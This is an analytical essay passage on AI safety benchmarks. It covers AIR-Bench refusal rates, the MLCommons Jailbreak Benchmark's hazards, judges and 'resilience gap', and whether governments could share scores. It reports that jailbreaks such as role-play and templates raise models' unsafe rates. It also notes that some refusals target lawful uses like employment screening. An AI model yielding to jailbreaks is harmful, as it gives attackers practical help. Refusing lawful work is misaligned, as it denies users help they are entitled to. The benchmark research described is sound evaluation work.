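AIR-Bench 2024 was an early attempt at a common test, and it turned the taxonomy into 5,694 harmful requests. Some were written in an uncommon dialect or claimed the backing of an authority, so the test included mild jailbreaks. Zeng and colleagues tried it on 22 models, all now old. Average refusal rates ranged from 15% for Databricks' DBRX to 89% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. No model refused consistently in every category that the EU, US or Chinese policies covered.

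That result doesn't show that the models broke any law. AIR-Bench counts it as a failure when a model complies with a request to make decisions about employment, and Claude 3 Sonnet refused fewer than 20% of these requests. But the EU regulates AI that screens job applicants rather than banning it, so a model that helps an employer may be lawful. Refusal rates are a better measure for requests that nobody should fulfil than for uses that are legal with proper oversight.

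Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, identify another problem, which is that refusal rates ignore how often people make each kind of request. They propose multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of AIR-Bench's self-harm requests and 84.8% of its requests for sexual content. Those topics made up 0.05% and 5.93% of a set of real conversations, so the formula gives

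(1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001 for self-harm, and

(1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009 for sexual content.

The second figure is about 800 times the first. (The paper gives a lower figure for sexual content, 0.0012, which does not follow from its formula.) However, the calculation leaves out severity. Requests for help breaking into a clinic are presumably rare, but one good answer could do more damage than a thousand explicit stories. Of the 210 safety benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

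### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

In October 2026 the industry group MLCommons published a test specifically for jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) lists harms and attacks separately and then combines them, so a jailbreak doesn't have to be assigned to one harm. A Chinese taxonomy from 2023 did much the same, with eight kinds of harmful scenario and six kinds of attack, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026).

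The benchmark covers eleven hazards:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
- hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property and sexual content

Hacking has no hazard of its own, so the clinic break-in would presumably count as a non-violent crime.

MLCommons chose twelve existing jailbreaks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and keeps their identity secret so that developers cannot train against them. It selected 24 harmful requests for each hazard, or 264 in total, and favoured ones that most models handled safely but at least two did not. MLCommons tested eight open-weight models on every request, first in plain form and then in versions rewritten as jailbreaks, each a single text message.

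A group of AI judges scored each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" measures whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. A model that condemns burglary and then explains how to pick the lock therefore still fails. The main result is the "resilience gap":

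gap = unsafe rate under attack − unsafe rate for plain requests.

Jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate across all models from 11.08% to 18.65%. The rise was much larger for violent crimes (from 1.56% to 16.67%) and indiscriminate weapons (from 3.65% to 17.85%). Models usually refuse plain requests of these kinds, so there are more refusals for jailbreaks to overcome. Role-play and templates worked best, with an average unsafe rate of 35.7%.

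Three larger models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro, had negative gaps, which means they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. In FAR.AI's tests, however, simple jailbreaks succeeded against V4 Pro at least 98% of the time. The two tests used different requests and judges, but averaging across attacks could also explain much of the difference. Suppose one of the eleven attacks in the published results always works on a model and the other ten never do. The model's unsafe rate under attack is then 1/11, or about 9%. If its rate for plain requests is 11%, the gap is negative, even though anyone who uses the attack that works will succeed every time. An attacker can choose the most effective jailbreak, so a regulator should want to see the highest success rate for any single attack as well as the average.

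The automated judges are another weakness. When checked against human labels, they passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, they would flag about 38% of a perfectly safe model's responses. The reported averages are far below that, so the judges must have raised fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the human-labelled responses, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the scores.

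Some of the baseline rates are also based on very few unsafe responses. Each rate covers 192 responses, from 24 plain requests per hazard to each of eight models. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses, and the 3.65% for weapons is seven.

Finally, all of the benchmark's grades except the top one compare a model with a reference model. The top grade requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less. A "good" grade means an unsafe rate between half and one and a half times the reference's, so a model graded "good" could still have a high unsafe rate. The results cover no closed models, agents, images or longer conversations. Maple and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe this version partly as a way to learn how to build a better one.

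### What a shared score could not settle

Better judges and more requests would not settle which outputs count as harmful. Suppose model A fulfils 2% of jailbroken requests for help with break-ins and 40% of those for material attacking the Chinese state, while model B has the opposite rates. Both average 21%, but an American regulator would prefer A and a Chinese regulator would probably prefer B.

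Governments could negotiate the weight of each category, but that would not help when they want opposite answers, as China and the United States do on some political questions. AIR 2024 describes China's pressure on companies to avoid some of its political risks as censorship, and Chinese regulators are unlikely to accept a benchmark built on that view.

The MLCommons list avoids part of this dispute because it has no category for political dissent, though countries also disagree about hate and defamation. Separate scores for each hazard would let each government use only the scores for hazards it accepts. MLCommons has these scores for individual models but does not publish them because it cannot yet give reliable margins of error.

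Weapons are probably the best candidate for a shared score. China's framework, the EU's code, NIST's profile and Japan's guide all cover them, and few governments would defend a chatbot that helps a stranger make nerve gas. But MLCommons expects never to publish individual models' results on weapons, because they could show attackers which model to use. Governments would need confidential access to the results and would have to trust whoever ran the test. They would find it harder to agree on hacking, since defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. The industry's Jailbreak Rating Framework covers hacking, but it rates individual jailbreaks, not whole models.

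Governments might find it easier to agree on which incidents to report. The GCSP opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* proposes a shared definition of a critical incident and a reporting window of about 72 hours. Its examples of such incidents include failures of biological safeguards and autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm. The clinic break-in might not qualify, because a person carried it out with a chatbot's advice.
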